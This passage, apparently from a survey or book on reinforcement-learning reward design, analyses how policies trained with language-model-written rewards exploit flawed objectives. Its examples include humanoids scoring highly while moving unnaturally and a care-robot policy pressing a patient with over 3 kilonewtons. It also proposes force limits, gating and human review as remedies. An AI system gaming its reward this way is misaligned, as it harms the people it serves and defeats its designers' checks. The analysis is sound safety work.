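The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also judged how natural the policies' behaviour looked. Of 67 learned humanoid policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, at 2 or below on a five-point scale.

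That result alone doesn't show that a high reward leads to strange behaviour, because the low-scoring humanoids looked strange too. On these two tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand provide better evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies. The flaw is therefore in the reference reward, not just in how the policies learned. For walking, that reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and small control effort, none of which requires the humanoid to face forwards or put one foot in front of the other.

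On these tasks, most methods in the study ranked candidates by that same reference reward, so the searches could favour candidates that benefited from its flaws.

The problem is less common elsewhere. Across all the benchmarks, the raters gave 75 clips a high score for completing the task and judged 11 of them (15%) clearly unnatural.

A more dangerous case came from a simulated care task in which a robot arm scratches a person's itch. One learned policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

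Leaving force out of an objective can easily lead to excessive force. If the reward gives 1 for each step on which the tool touches the right spot, pressing with 5 newtons earns the same per step as pressing with 3,000. The harder press may even earn more in total, because a tool held firmly in place is less likely to lose contact.

The benchmark's reference reward contains terms for contact force, so complete omission can't be the explanation. The terms may penalise excessive force too weakly, or the force may have been too brief to matter much, since one violent step is only a thousandth of an episode. Either way, the objective lacked an effective limit on peak force. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward, which is meant to reflect human preferences and which the search had not used.

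The paper hypothesizes that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Testing this would require human ratings of winners from small and large searches on the same tasks.

### How people compare

Human experts also write faulty rewards. In the study by Booth and colleagues described earlier, practitioners designed a reward for the hungry-and-thirsty grid by choosing just four numbers. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. This is another case of restricted scope, since many of the rewards worked only in the easier layouts.

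One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This ranking is plausible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step. An agent that walks to the food has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On a nine-step walk, it has only a 39% chance of arriving able to eat, and it loses 1 on every step that it is both hungry and thirsty.

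Many participants also chose poorly among their own attempts. Booth and colleagues retested the rewards of 22 people who had each tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one person's earlier reward led to a cumulative task score of 138,092, while the final one led to 1,031. The test is demanding because that person may have tuned the final reward for another algorithm.

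Trial and error is just as common in research projects. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had published driving systems. All eight who described their process had adjusted their rewards by hand until the policy seemed satisfactory.

These results don't show whether people or models make more mistakes. The practitioners' failure rate was 53%, while Yang and colleagues found that about 10% of Eureka's rewards on two-handed tasks let the agent earn high reward without succeeding, but the two studies measured failure differently. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as a failure if its best policy was wrong in any layout, while Yang and colleagues looked at what agents learned in training. The practitioners were also mostly students working on one small puzzle, and they tried about four rewards each, whereas Eureka tries 80 per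 search. Eureka's wins over human-written rewards don't settle the question either, because those comparisons use the task score, which can't be used to detect policies that exploit that score.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

The DrEureka prompt adds a safety instruction to the description of the running task. The instruction states that the policy will run on a real robot, calls for steady, smooth movement, and sets specific targets, such as keeping the torso about 0.34 metres above the ground and the joints within their limits.

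| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Task and safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |

The robot ran slightly slower in the simulator but could now run in the real world. Both policies trained with fixed physics. Also varying properties such as friction and mass during training, within ranges that GPT-4 proposed, raised the average real-world speed to 1.66, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed reward and training setup.

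Ma and colleagues prefer giving the language model a safety instruction over adding safety terms after the search, because the terms must be balanced with the rest of the reward. A penalty that is too large can make the robot so cautious that it barely moves.

The test compares one finished reward from each prompt, so luck in the search could explain some of the difference. The instructions also depend on the writer's knowledge. Someone who understood legged robots chose the torso height and the joint limits, and people can't write instructions about dangers they haven't thought of.

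The instruction changes only what GPT-4 proposes. The search still selected rewards by the speed score, which has no term for posture or joint limits, so a candidate with weaker safety terms could have been selected in a later round.

### Gating

The two DrEureka rewards also combine their terms differently. Without the safety instruction, GPT-4 added three terms, one for speed and two for smooth movement. With it, GPT-4 multiplied five terms, for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. When terms are multiplied, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole reward. If the torso is 20 centimetres too low, the height term falls to 0.37. If any joint passes its limit, the reward for that step is zero.

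When reward terms are added rather than multiplied, a robot that drags its hip can make up for a low score on the height term by running faster. Some of the improvement on the real robot may therefore come from multiplying the terms, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of including the terms at all.

A gate can only enforce conditions that the code includes. The humanoid reference reward is also a product of terms, and hopping backwards satisfies them. Adding conditions helps only if they measure the right thing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that each added shaping term also gives the policy something new to exploit. For instance, if a gate on "hand contact" measures distance, the policy can earn reward by holding the hand close without touching.

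### Adding force limits and naturalness to the objective

A force limit is easy to write once the designer knows that force matters. One option is to subtract

$$c \cdot \max(0,\, f - f_{\max})$$

where $f$ is the contact force, $f_{\max}$ is the limit and $c$ is a weight. Suppose the limit is 50 newtons, $c$ is 0.01, and each step of correct contact earns 1. A single step at 3,000 newtons then costs 29.5, or about 30 steps of contact. If the code instead squeezed the penalty into the range from 0 to 1, as many model-written terms do, the same step would cost no more than one step of contact. For dangerous forces, a penalty without an upper bound is therefore safer, and ending the episode as a failure is safer still.

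The task score also needs to include the force limit. Otherwise, the search may drop the penalty if rewards without it score slightly higher. Counting an attempt as successful only if the force never exceeds the limit also avoids the averaging problem, since a single step over the limit makes the attempt fail.

Naturalness is harder to add because people agree on it less, including the two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. They were highly confident in 60% of their naturalness ratings on the Meta-World arm tasks and 47% on the care tasks. On the humanoid tasks they were always confident, but they gave nearly every policy the lowest rating, so ranking those policies by naturalness would barely separate them. A search could still use the ratings to reject a winning policy, or ask a person to describe what looks wrong, which would give the language model feedback it can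 use.

Naturalness may also conflict with the score, as it did when most people preferred the slower of Eureka's running humanoids. A designer who adds naturalness to the objective must decide how much speed to give up for it.

### Reviewing what policies do

A person who watches a policy can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. Human comments made a large difference in the Gran Turismo searches, for example.

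Video alone would probably not have exposed the scratching policy, because force is nearly invisible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the camera view hid the outcome in some clips. The model judge scored those clips anyway, but the human raters noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again. Reviewers therefore need measurements such as peak force alongside the video, and the option to say that they can't tell.

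Low confidence wasn't a good guide to where the errors were, so the study gives little support for saving time by checking only the ratings that reviewers are unsure about. High-confidence completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.19 on average, medium-confidence ones by 0.32 and low-confidence ones by 0.27. The differences are uncertain, and the benchmark score is itself unreliable on some tasks.

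Reviewers can also judge the reward instead of the policy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. If the person prefers a short, gentle scratch but the reward ranks a long, forceful one higher, the designer can fix the reward before using it. The paper warns that the measure will be misleading if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really wants. The measure also can't reveal a shortcut that doesn't appear in any of the behaviours being compared.

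Finally, a designer can keep one measurement out of the search and use it only to check the winner. The human-preference reward exposed the scratching policy this way. The check stops working if the designer keeps running new searches until one passes, because the measurement then becomes part of the selection and the search can exploit it too.

### Reading the reward code

Model-written rewards are easier to inspect than learned ones, which are usually neural networks fitted to examples or preferences. A person can't read a network's weights and see that it ignores force, and testing it on more data may not help enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a bad policy, mainly because training leads the policy into situations that the data hardly covered. Written code can also fail in new situations,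 but a reader can at least work out what reward it would give there.

The DrEureka code for a robot hand that spins a cube shows what reading can reveal. Ma and colleagues set a target of 0.25 radians per second because the simulator sometimes reported extreme speeds, and they explain that the policy gets no explicit reward for going faster. But for a speed $\omega$ above the target, the printed function pays

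$$0.25 + \big(1 - e^{0.25 - \omega}\big)$$

At 1.25 radians per second this reward is 0.88, more than three times its value at the target speed. The code also defines a coefficient for penalising angular velocity but never uses it. The prompt did allow faster rotation, and neither oddity stopped the hand from working, but someone reading the code could find both within minutes.

It is much harder to read code and predict the behaviour it will produce. Another DrEureka reward trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. Its two main terms are

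$$1.5\,e^{(z - 2r)/7} \quad \text{and} \quad 2\,e^{-d/5}$$

where $z$ is the height of the robot's body, $r$ is the ball's radius and $d$ is the distance from a foot to the top of the ball, averaged over the feet after the exponential. The first term is zero if the body is lower than the top of the ball. All the lengths are in metres, so both terms barely change while the robot is on the ball. Raising the body by 30 centimetres increases the first by about 4%, and moving the feet from 40 to 10 centimetres from the top increases the second by about 6%.

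The real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the lab, on a strap that kept it within range, even though this reward seems to give it almost no guidance. This is probably because the robot receives reward again for every extra step on the ball, so it gets the most reward by not falling off, and the fine detail of the two terms hardly matters.

Practitioners in the grid study often failed to add up the total reward for an episode, even though they had only their own four reward values to consider. A reader of model-written code can calculate this total for the intended behaviour and for a few likely shortcuts, such as touching the cube until time runs out. This check will catch the shortcuts the reader thinks of, but training may still produce others.
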